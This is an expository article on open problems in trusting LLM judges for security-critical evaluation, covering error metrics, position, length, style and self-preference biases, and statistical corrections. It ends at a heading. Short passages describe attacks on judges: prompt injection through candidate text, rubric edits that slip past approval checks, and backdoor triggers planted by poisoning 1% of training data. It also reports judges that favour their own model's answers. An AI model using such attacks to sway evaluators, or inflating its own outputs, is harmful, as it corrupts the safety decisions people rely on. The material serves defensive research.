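# Open research problems in making LLM judges trustworthy for security-critical evaluation

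## What an LLM judge is, and where its verdicts carry security decisions

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, compares or classifies the outputs of another system, usually another language model. Developers turned to judges because expert graders are slow and expensive, while older automatic measures are fast but crude. BLEU and ROUGE, for example, count the words that a text shares with a reference text, which works poorly for open-ended writing (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the method and was the first to study it systematically. In that study, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Judges also favoured answers in a particular position, longer answers and possibly their own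 answers.

Those biases persist. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that judges tend to favour outputs from their own model family, and that evaluators have to test a judge on the specific task before trusting it. RAND, the American research organisation, describes existing judges as biased, fragile and inconsistent with expert judgement, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields.

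### The judge as a function

In symbols, a judge is a function

V = J(X, R, C)

X is the candidate, the output being judged, or a set of candidates. R is the rubric of written criteria. C is the context, which includes the request that the tested model received and perhaps a reference answer, example verdicts and format instructions. V is the verdict, which can be a score, a label, a choice or a ranking. Judging is pointwise with one candidate ("did this reply comply with a harmful request?"), pairwise with two ("which reply is better?") and listwise with more than two, in which case the judge returns a ranking.

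*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) uses almost this definition but includes the rubric in the context. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria and the reference answer separately. Listing them separately is more useful for security because different people can change each part.

An LLM judge is a model together with a prompt. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) treats each such pairing as a separate judge and tests 37 models with five types of prompt against known labels. An accuracy figure reported for a model without its prompt therefore doesn't identify which judge was measured.

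### One verdict, from output to decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot will write a phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving up their passwords. A program sends the request to the chatbot and stores the reply, called the candidate. Another program pastes the request, the candidate and the rubric into a template for the judge. The judge therefore receives the candidate and the grading instructions as one continuous text, and nothing in that format forces it to follow only the instructions. This allows prompt injection, in which text inside a candidate is written to look like a command.

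The judge generates an answer, often some reasoning followed by a label. Its answer may differ between runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, notes that model outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Next, a parser extracts the label. If the label is missing or garbled, the pipeline has to retry, drop the case, or assign a default label, and each choice can change the final result. An aggregation step then turns hundreds of labels into a rate. Finally, a person or a script compares the rate with a threshold and releases the model or holds it back.

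*AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a project on automated security analysis of open mobile-network equipment, shows these stages in practice. Its judge, Gemma-4-31B-IT, comes from a different family than the models it scores. The judge's prompt contains the question, the reference answer, the candidate and the item's rubric, always in that order, and a strict parser rejects malformed verdicts. The project says the fixed order reduces position bias, but it only gives every item the same layout, and any effect of that layout on scores remains. Two more judges, both from the Qwen2.5 family, score the same answers, and the project measures how closely the judges' rankings agree. This is a sensible check on whether the result depends on one model, though it can't detect a mistake that all three models share.

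### What a wrong verdict costs

A judge can approve a bad output (a false pass) or reject a good one (a false alarm), and the harm from each error depends on how the verdict is used.

The phishing test is an example of jailbreak measurement. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge labels the model's response as compliant. False passes lower this rate and make the model look safer than it is, while false alarms raise it and make a harmless attack look dangerous and a good defence look useless.

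Release documents draw on similar scores. OpenAI's safety evaluations hub describes an automatic grader that checks whether the model avoided unsafe output and whether it complied with benign requests. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model did better at both than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an automated behavioral audit on which the model was a "slight regression" from Opus 5 in overall misaligned behavior. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial description of the procedure, says that one model probes the target in simulated scenarios and a separate judge scores it on roughly 30 dimensions, over 2,300 sessions. A modest change in the judge's error rate could create or hide a slight regression. When a verdict decides whether a model is released, a false pass releases a dangerous model, while a false alarm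 delays a sound one or leads its developers to try to fix a fault it doesn't have.

A guardrail filters live traffic, which leaves less time to correct a wrong verdict. A false pass shows a user harmful text immediately. A false alarm can block a nurse who asks about lethal doses, and enough false alarms drive people to a product with weaker filters.

When the verdict serves as a training reward, errors compound. Training reinforces whatever behaviour led to a false pass, so the model does it more often, and it also makes good behaviour less common when the judge raises false alarms about it.

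Judges also help with vulnerability triage, the sorting of possible flaws in software. Al Masoud and colleagues describe HyVD-VP, a system in which a judge reconciles an analysis of the code with the results of test runs and issues the final verdict. The system found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities across six enterprise projects. If a judge wrongly dismisses a real vulnerability during triage, no one investigates it further. False alarms waste engineers' time, and engineers who get too many of them stop reading the alerts.

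### Counting the errors

Evaluators measure a judge with a calibration set, a small sample that has both human labels and judge verdicts. They treat the human label as the truth. Here are 1,000 invented verdicts from a jailbreak test, where "positive" means the model complied with the harmful request.

| | Judge: complied | Judge: did not comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: complied | 80 | 20 | 100 |
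| Human label: did not comply | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

- Sensitivity, the share of true positives that the judge calls positive: 80/100 = 0.80.
- Specificity, the share of true negatives that the judge calls negative: 810/900 = 0.90.
- Precision, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right: 80/170 = 0.47.
- Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one: 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70. A perfect judge gets 1 and an uninformative one gets 0.

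The judge is right 89% of the time, but a judge that always answered "did not comply" would be right 90% of the time, even though its Youden's J would be 0. The first judge's verdicts also give an attack success rate of 17% when the true rate is 10%, because its 90 false alarms outnumber its 20 misses.

Precision depends heavily on how common the positives are. If the model complied with half of all requests, the same judge's precision would rise to 0.89. If it complied with 1%, precision would fall to about 0.07, and more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Sensitivity and specificity would stay the same, since each depends on only one row of the table. But they can change under distribution shift, when people use the judge on material that differs from what they validated it on. For example, a judge that catches 80% of last year's jailbreaks may catch a smaller share of this year's.

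Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* for choosing judges by Youden's J, because J is the factor by which a judge shrinks a true difference between two models. If a second model really complied with 20% of requests, the judge in the table would report 24%, and a true gap of ten points would look like seven. They give a real example with 1,000 samples, 83 of them policy violations. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B missed 36 and raised 69. Plain accuracy favours B (0.90 against 0.85), but Youden's J favours A (0.61 against 0.49), so A is the better judge for comparing models. For a guardrail, the choice also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so an operator should prefer it only if one missed violation is worse than four false alarms.

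Aggregation can magnify a small error. Suppose the pipeline tries each request three times and counts the model as broken if the judge flags any of the three replies. With a specificity of 0.90 and independent errors, the judge would wrongly flag at least one reply to 27% (1 − 0.9³) of the requests that the model handles safely every time. Errors on similar replies are rarely independent, so the real figure would probably be between 10% and 27%.

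Errors in the human labels carry over into all of these figures. Al Masoud and colleagues report a study by Shi and colleagues in which people assessed patches for software bugs. Raters working independently reached a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement improved substantially once they shared a structured rubric.

### Who can interfere, and with what

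The candidate's author controls only X. The author may be a person who submits text to a leaderboard or a model in training that happens to produce phrasing the judge rewards, and may never see the rubric or the competing candidates. Al Masoud and colleagues review several attacks that need no further access. The usual measure of success is the manipulation rate, the share of verdicts that an attack changes in the attacker's favour.

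*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies an editor who controls the rubric, R, but can't touch the judge's weights, the requests or the candidates. The editor can check edits against small samples of data. The paper defines an edit as dangerous if the judge's agreement with a trusted reference falls by no more than a small tolerance on the benchmark the team uses to approve rubrics, but by more than a set margin on the material where the team will actually use the judge. Such edits would pass an approval test on the benchmark alone, yet they cut accuracy by up to 9.5% on helpfulness and 27.9% on harmlessness, and models trained on the resulting labels picked up the bias.

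If J is a model trained specifically for judging, whoever supplies its training data can influence its verdicts. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a judge inflate the score of any candidate containing them. Poisoning 1% of the training data tripled the adversary's score. The adversary also controlled the candidate, which was necessary to insert the trigger. Merging the judge's weights with those of other models brought the manipulation rate close to zero, which is encouraging, but operators have to think to apply this defense.

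The operator of the pipeline can change every part of it, including the judge, the template, the parser, the threshold and the records. Even an honest operator can bias the verdicts, for example by trying six judge prompts and keeping the one with the most pleasing result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to tune their settings on data separate from what they report, and to keep the judge's logs as well as the tested model's. These rules make tampering easier to detect afterwards, but only if someone other than the operator can check.

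One person can hold several of these positions. A company that trains a model, writes the rubric and runs the judge holds most of them.

### The open problems on record

Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed research on the security of LLM judges. They searched Google Scholar, IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, Springer and ScienceDirect for "LLM-as-a-Judge" with terms such as "security", "privacy", "toxicity" and "reliability". Of the 863 works they analysed, they kept 45. They favoured top-ranked journals and conferences, excluded surveys, duplicates and papers not in English, and admitted a preprint only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations. The citation rule is a serious drawback in a field this young because it excludes preprints written only by newer researchers. The review also contains less evidence on attacks than its total of 45 papers suggests, because only eight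 of them present attacks on a judge. Most of the others use judges to evaluate something or test judges for bias.

Their open problems fall under three headings. On prompt manipulation, they ask for judges that withstand adversarial text, methods that detect injection, and defences for the whole pipeline. On position bias, they want evaluation that gives the same result whatever the order of the candidates, more robust ranking methods, and ways to measure and reduce the bias. On length and style, they call for metrics that put factual correctness first, corrections for length, and methods that separate how well an answer reads from what it contains.

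The list is reasonable, but it omits rubric edits and poisoned training data, although the same review describes both attacks at length. Its items are also goals with no measure of success. For example, the list gives no limit for tolerable position bias at a release gate and no way to show that a judge stays below it. Three harder questions underlie these goals.

An evaluator may be unable to tell judge error from a real difference in quality. If a judge prefers the longer of two answers, that answer may be better or just padded. If a new version of a model raises more alarms than the old one, the model may have become more dangerous, or it may have picked up a style that triggers false alarms.

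An open problem is whether anyone can certify that an LLM judge is robust. A certificate is a guarantee, with stated assumptions and confidence, that an error rate or a verdict stays within a bound. Passing a test against known attacks doesn't provide that guarantee, because an attacker could try a different one.

A pipeline might still reach the right decision when a judge is wrong or compromised if it uses a panel, in which a fixed rule combines the verdicts of several judges. Ding and colleagues tried combining judges against their rubric edits, and it reduced the drift but did not remove it. All the judges on such a panel still read the same doctored rubric.

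## Style against content: a test of nine bias corrections

Testing whether length alone sways a judge's verdict requires answers that differ in length and little else. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built 375 pairs of answers on this principle to measure four biases in five judges: the effects of an answer's position, its length, its formatting and whether the judge's own model wrote it.

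The study, which appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, also tested ways to correct these biases. Soumik counts nine strategies, but one of them is the plain prompt with no correction, and the paper's tables cover only four of the other eight:

- An order swap runs the judge twice with the answers in opposite positions and records a tie if the verdicts disagree.
- A rubric makes the judge score five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity.
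- Chain-of-thought prompting makes the judge reason step by step before its verdict.
- The combined correction puts the rubric and the reasoning into one prompt and swaps the order as well.

The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. Soumik ran them between April and June 2025, so the results come from models well behind today's best.

### Changing one thing at a time

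A fair judge should call a tie in most of the pairs. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer with the suspect feature, minus the share in which it picks the other answer. A judge that picks the longer answer in 60% of pairs, picks the shorter one in 20% and calls a tie in the rest would score +0.40.

To test for position bias, Soumik put the same text in both slots. No judge had a bias score above 0.04. Zheng and colleagues had found in 2023 that most judges favoured the first answer, but Soumik concludes that better training has since made the problem negligible.

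I would not go that far on this evidence, since a judge can notice that two texts are identical and still favour the first when two different answers are close in quality. Soumik's verdict counts on 400 pairs of real answers suggest this happens. After the order swap, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 34 fewer wins to the first answer but only 8 fewer to the second. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the drops were 28 and 6. If the judges were merely erratic, the two drops should be roughly equal. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found severe position bias even in judges that gave highly repeatable verdicts.

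To test for length bias, Soumik had a model expand 50 answers from about 64 words to about 178 without adding facts. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version was more complete. A judge that chose by length alone would pick the longer answer in both sets, while a judge that chose by content would pick it only in the second. All five judges picked the complete answer in at least 88% of the truncated pairs. On the padded pairs, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter answer.

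Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, so its sign is uncertain. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. An earlier version of the analysis confused an answer's position with its length, and one passage of the paper still contains the old conclusion that every judge prefers brevity. Norman and colleagues found length bias below 0.011 in all 21 of their judges, so the size of this bias probably depends a lot on the test.

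To test for style bias, Soumik presented the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which produces headings, bullet points and bold type, and ran each pair in both orders. Style bias was the largest bias by a wide margin in four of the five judges. The exception was Llama, whose length bias was slightly larger.

| Judge | Style bias | Length bias | Length bias after combined correction | Agreement with people | Agreement after combined correction |
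|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.36 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.56 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.28 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

The combined correction raised agreement with people the most, but it pushed four of the five judges towards longer answers and left style bias at 0.73 for Claude and 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chain-of-thought prompting alone lowered those two scores to 0.49 and 0.60. A correction can evidently make a judge agree with people more often without making it less biased, perhaps in this case because the people also liked longer answers.

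### How much of the agreement is luck

The agreement figures come from MT-Bench, a set of answers to general questions that people have compared in pairs. Soumik used 400 of these comparisons and counted a tie as correct only if the human label was also a tie. The highest agreement was 71.0%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined correction.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa adjusts for it:

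κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the people chose their labels independently, each at their usual rates. Flash chose the first answer 173 times, the second 162 times and a tie 65 times. The corresponding counts for the human labels were 158, 145 and 97. Multiplying the two shares for each label and adding the products gives p_e = 0.357, so κ = (0.710 − 0.357) / (1 − 0.357) = 0.549, a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

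Soumik's main claim is that a cheap model with the right correction can outperform more expensive ones. Flash cost about a fifteenth as much per verdict as Claude Sonnet 4. But its lead over Claude and Llama was only 1.5 points, or six pairs out of 400, and each score has a margin of error of about five points. Picking the best of 25 configurations also inflates the winner's score.

Four corrections on five judges make 20 comparisons with the plain prompt. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of them would look significant by chance even if no correction worked. The Holm-Bonferroni method guards against this by ranking the p-values and requiring the smallest to fall below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails.

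In Soumik's main regression, five gains passed the ordinary significance threshold, and three remained significant after Holm-Bonferroni adjustment: the combined correction for Claude (+11.5 points) and Flash (+7.5), and chain-of-thought prompting for Claude (+7.3). Soumik also ran McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs that one version of the judge gets right and the other gets wrong. On that test, Claude's chain-of-thought gain has a p-value of 0.004, above its threshold of 0.0028, so only the two combined-correction gains remain significant. The paper reports three significant gains in some places and two in others. I would trust the two combined-correction gains and treat the third as likely. No correction detectably helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o, but the study could not reliably detect gains smaller than four or five points.

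The results differ considerably on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. This is closer to security work, where someone may deliberately make a bad answer look good. The combined correction cut Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. The order swap cut GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 62.3%, because it turns inconsistent verdicts into ties and a tie is never right on LLMBar. Chain-of-thought prompting raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%. An operator who chose Llama's correction by its MT-Bench score would have made Llama much worse at spotting bad answers that look good.

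### When good formatting deserves to win

Whether a preference for Markdown is an error depends on the rubric. A numbered list may be a good reason to prefer a reply when the judge is deciding which one would help a reader more, but bold type shouldn't matter when the judge is deciding whether a reply gives instructions for making a weapon. Soumik's breakdown by topic suggests that readability plays some part in the preference. Claude picked Markdown every time in mathematics and factual questions, where structure plausibly helps, and showed no net preference in creative writing.

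To test whether the judges' preference for Markdown was bias, Soumik compared it with human preferences. Two annotators, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the style pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. Soumik concludes that the four judges' excess over the human rate is bias.

The sample is tiny, but a larger one wouldn't fix the main problem, which is that the two annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely better than chance. If Markdown is slightly easier to read, inconsistent people would pick it slightly more than half the time, while a perfectly consistent judge would pick it every time. The annotators also saw rendered headings and bullet points, whereas a language model reads the raw symbols.

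A better experiment would vary format and correctness separately. The judge would compare a right answer in prose with a wrong one in Markdown, then the same answers with the formats swapped. If formatting only breaks ties, the judge will pick the right answer both times. If formatting outweighs content, accuracy will fall when the wrong answer is in Markdown. The experimenter could find out whether Markdown helps readers by testing how quickly and accurately they answer questions about each version, rather than asking which they prefer.

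### Searching for biases nobody has listed

All of this requires someone to suspect a bias first. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. It starts with seven known biases and pairs of answers, one better than the other. A teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse answer to exploit one of these biases while trying to preserve the answer's original outcome. The judge under study picks a winner and explains its choice. When it picks wrongly, the program prompts it to justify the mistake in more depth, which tends to reveal more of what influenced its choice. The teacher model then identifies possible new biases from these explanations and merges duplicates.

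Each candidate bias is then tested on JudgeBench, a benchmark whose answers are objectively right or wrong. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers to exploit the bias, which is added to the list if the judge makes more errors than before. The loop runs up to four times. The biases it found include a "novelty bias" towards new or unusual information and an "exact match bias" towards answers that copy the wording of a source, even when another answer is equally good.

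The entry test accepts any rise in the error rate, however small, so some candidates will pass by chance. Lai and colleagues searched only seven small open models because closed ones cost too much. But they also used the method to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, and four of the five powerful models they tested did no better than guessing, which suggests that the problem is not limited to small models.

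### Judges and their own answers

Self-preference is particularly hard to isolate because a strong model's answers may deserve to win. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, approached this by comparing answers of nearly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. The measure is

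β = ρ − ρ_null

where ρ is the share of these pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times. The baseline, ρ_null, is the share of pairs between other models in which the judge picks a designated answer both times.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, +0.307 (0.741 − 0.434). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, which means it favoured other models' answers. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three showed no significant bias.

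Subtracting the baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, can't remove a judge's general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, though they argue that it does. The baseline includes each pair of other models twice, with each answer taking a turn as the designated one. It therefore equals half the share of pairs that the judge decides consistently, whatever the judge prefers. A judge that favors bullet points and writes many of them would still get a positive β. The scores also depend on which answers the two scoring models rate as equal.

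*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, reports a more uniform result on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. All eight judges favoured their own answers, even those whose answers the panel ranked near the bottom. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Telling judges which model wrote each answer did not explain the effect, so hiding the names is unlikely to remove it. The two studies measure different things, which may be why their results differ in direction. When a developer uses a model to grade its successor, the score is inflated whether the judge recognises its own writing or simply favours that style.

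Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference in four models by having the judge choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority verdict. The average reduction was 31.5%, though LongCat's 69.9% accounts for much of it. Chain-of-thought prompting, which had reduced style bias in Soumik's study, sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

### Are stronger models fairer judges?

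Stronger models tend to be more accurate judges. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues tested 13 judges in *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from Soumik's, with the same main title) and found that only the best and largest agreed reasonably well with people. But the evidence that fairness improves along with accuracy is poor.

In Soumik's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had slightly more style bias than the cheaper Flash. Yang and colleagues tested whether 20 models could pick the better of two answers when the difference was large. Thirteen were right at least 80% of the time, but only three of those had a self-preference score within 0.08 of zero. The 13 models scored between 81% and 87% on 100 pairs each, which is too close to rank them, so the study can't show that bias grows with ability, only that a capable judge can still be biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found self-preference in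 two reasoning models, and it was not necessarily weaker than in ordinary language models.

BiasScope found 48 biases in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 27 in the 7-billion model and 19 in the 14-billion model. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models are less affected. But rewriting that exploited those biases raised the three models' error rates by 4.5, 4.7 and 10.1 percentage points respectively. The smallest model was already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose, so the larger two make a better comparison. The 14-billion model's error rate was 5.7 points lower than the 7-billion model's before the rewriting and 0.3 points lower afterwards.

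### What Google's audit would catch

In October 2026 Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges. As Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, the guidance recommends checking whether repeated runs give the same score, comparing the judge with human experts using chance-corrected measures such as kappa, and using several judges. Some of these judges can score just one criterion each, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy.

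Repeated runs would expose an ambiguous rubric or an erratic judge, but not a judge that picks Markdown every time. Comparing judgments across models would not help much with this bias either, since four of Soumik's five judges, from three companies, shared the preference for Markdown.

The case for chance-corrected measures is stronger. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 judges that accepted over 96% of valid outputs but caught under 25% of invalid ones. Such judges would look excellent on a test set of mostly valid outputs. Majority voting reduced the worst error only slightly, from 17.6% to 14.8%, because most of the judges were lenient in the same way. Rejecting an output whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected reduced it to 2.8%, and a statistical correction based on human labels reduced it further.

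However, human labels are useful only in sufficient numbers. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests checking a judge against 30 to 50 human-rated examples, including many failures. That is enough to catch a judge that misses most bad outputs. But with 50 examples, a measured agreement of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points, larger than any gain in Soumik's MT-Bench results. Fifty pairs that differ only in formatting, each run in both orders, were enough to reveal a style bias of 0.76.

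## Comparing two models with an imperfect judge: the MMLU-Pro study

Human labels can correct a judge's totals as well as expose its biases. An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs in each direction can use the share of answers it marks correct to estimate the share that are correct. This is reasonably safe for a single model but riskier for comparing two, because the judge may be more accurate on one model's answers than on the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a common shortcut can then rank the worse model first, with a confidence interval that excludes the true value. Its test case is MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as mathematics, biology and law.

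### From the judge's count to the true accuracy

Here a positive is a correct answer. Let θ be the model's true accuracy, p the share of its answers that the judge marks correct, q1 the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The accepted answers are a mixture of right answers that the judge recognises, which make up θ·q1 of the total, and wrong answers that it lets through, which make up (1 − θ)(1 − q0). So

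p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, where J is Youden's J, q1 + q0 − 1. A model that gets everything wrong scores 1 − q0 and one that gets everything right scores q1, so raw scores are too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, which overrates any model below 75% accuracy and underrates any model above it.

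Solving the mixing equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1)

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The same formula can estimate a model's accuracy, θ, from an imperfect judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge marks 90% of correct answers as correct (q1 = 0.90) and 80% of incorrect answers as incorrect (q0 = 0.80). If it marks 62% of model A's answers correct, then θ = (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.60.

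Epidemiologists still use the formula, but its estimates can be very imprecise. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a health survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which an earlier validation study had measured on only 32 uninfected people. A safety evaluator estimating the rate of a rare failure would have the same problem if the judge's specificity had been measured on only a few dozen labelled safe replies.

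### What PPI++ does with the same labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for an unlucky sample. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed the version that Fiedler tests. For one model's accuracy it works like this:

1. People label a random sample of the model's answers, and the evaluator takes the share they mark correct.
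2. The judge marks the same sample and a much larger set of answers that nobody has labelled.
3. The evaluator subtracts the judge's share on the sample from its share on the large set. The judge makes the same kinds of mistake on both, so the difference mostly reflects whether the sample was unusually hard or easy for the model.
4. The evaluator multiplies this difference by a weight, λ, and adds it to the human share.

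In symbols, the estimate is

θ̂ = Ȳ_cal + λ(p̂_test − p̂_cal)

where Ȳ_cal is the human share on the labelled sample, and p̂_cal and p̂_test are the judge's shares on the sample and the large set. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original PPI. The λ with the lowest variance is Cov(Y, Ŷ) / [(1 + n/N)·Var(Ŷ)], where Y is the human label, Ŷ the judge's verdict, n the number of labelled answers and N the number of unlabelled ones. The evaluator estimates it from the data.

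For model A and a very large N, the best λ is about 0.71. Suppose people mark only 56% of 200 sampled answers correct because the sample happens to be hard. The judge accepts 59% of the sample and 62% of the large set. The estimate is then 0.56 + 0.71 × (0.62 − 0.59) = 0.581, which is about halfway from 0.56 to the true value of 0.60.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared PPI++ with Rogan-Gladen when the labels are a random sample from the model under test. They proved that, in large samples, PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance any well-behaved estimator can reach, and Rogan-Gladen's variance is always larger unless the judge is perfect.

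Their variance formulas also show how much a judge reduces the need for human labels. With a very large unlabelled set, PPI++ removes a share J²θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)] of the variance of the estimate from human labels alone. For model A's judge, with a J of 0.70, that share is one half, so 200 labels with the judge give the same precision as about 400 without it. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and a J of 0.30 would remove only about 9%, so 200 labels with that judge would give the same precision as about 220 without it.

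Rogan-Gladen benefits much less from the same judge. If the evaluator calibrates it on random answers from model A, its variance is almost identical to that of the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, J must exceed about 0.71 for Rogan-Gladen to beat simply counting the labels. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better reply. None met this condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

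With a weak judge, even PPI++ can fail to improve on the human labels alone. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes as labels and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% confidence intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++. A standard 90% interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be at most about 0.26 wide.

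### One calibration for two models

Rogan-Gladen's one practical advantage over PPI++ is that its labels are reusable. It needs only q1 and q0, so the labelled answers can come from another model and contain any mix of right and wrong ones. PPI++ needs a fresh random sample of labelled answers from every model.

Lee and colleagues state that a calibration set can be reused only if the probability of each verdict, given whether the answer is actually right or wrong, is the same on the calibration and test sets. The share of right answers can differ. In their simulation, Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased when test accuracy was 50% and calibration accuracy varied from 25% to 75%. With a calibration set that is 75% correct, the original PPI would return 60% instead of 50%.

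The condition fails if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose A's accuracy is 0.60 and B's is 0.63, but B's writing style makes its right answers harder to recognise, so q1 is 0.90 on A and 0.82 on B. Specificity is 0.80 on both. The judge accepts 0.63 × 0.82 + 0.37 × 0.20 = 0.591 of B's answers. Reusing A's calibration gives B an estimated accuracy of (0.591 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.558, which wrongly ranks B below A. B's own calibration gives the correct 0.391 / 0.62 = 0.63.

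The raw scores already had the order wrong, by 2.9 points, and the correction widened the error to 4.2 points. This follows from the formula. When both models share one calibration, the terms in q0 cancel and the estimated gap is

θ_B − θ_A = (p_B − p_A) / J

As long as J is positive, the corrected gap has the same sign as the raw one. Shared calibration therefore makes the higher-scoring model's lead look bigger but cannot correct a wrong ranking.

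Fiedler also shows that reusing A's calibration biases B's estimate by [θ_B·Δq1 − (1 − θ_B)·Δq0] / J_A, where Δq1 and Δq0 are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on B minus those on A. In the example, that is 0.63 × (−0.08) / 0.70 = −0.072. Switching to PPI++ while still sharing the labels doesn't help, because Fiedler proves that the estimate would then be unbiased only if λ = 1/J, which turns PPI++ into Rogan-Gladen.

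Fiedler simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points. In one set of runs, the judge's J was always 0.05 higher on model B, while its J on model A varied. The 95% intervals from the shared Rogan-Gladen correction missed the true gap too often even at moderate J, and missed it more often as J fell. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, kept coverage close to 95% throughout. In the other runs, J on model A was 0.30 and the judge's advantage on B rose from 0 to 0.30. When the advantage reached 0.30, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores and its intervals contained the true gap less often.

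### Mathematics and biology

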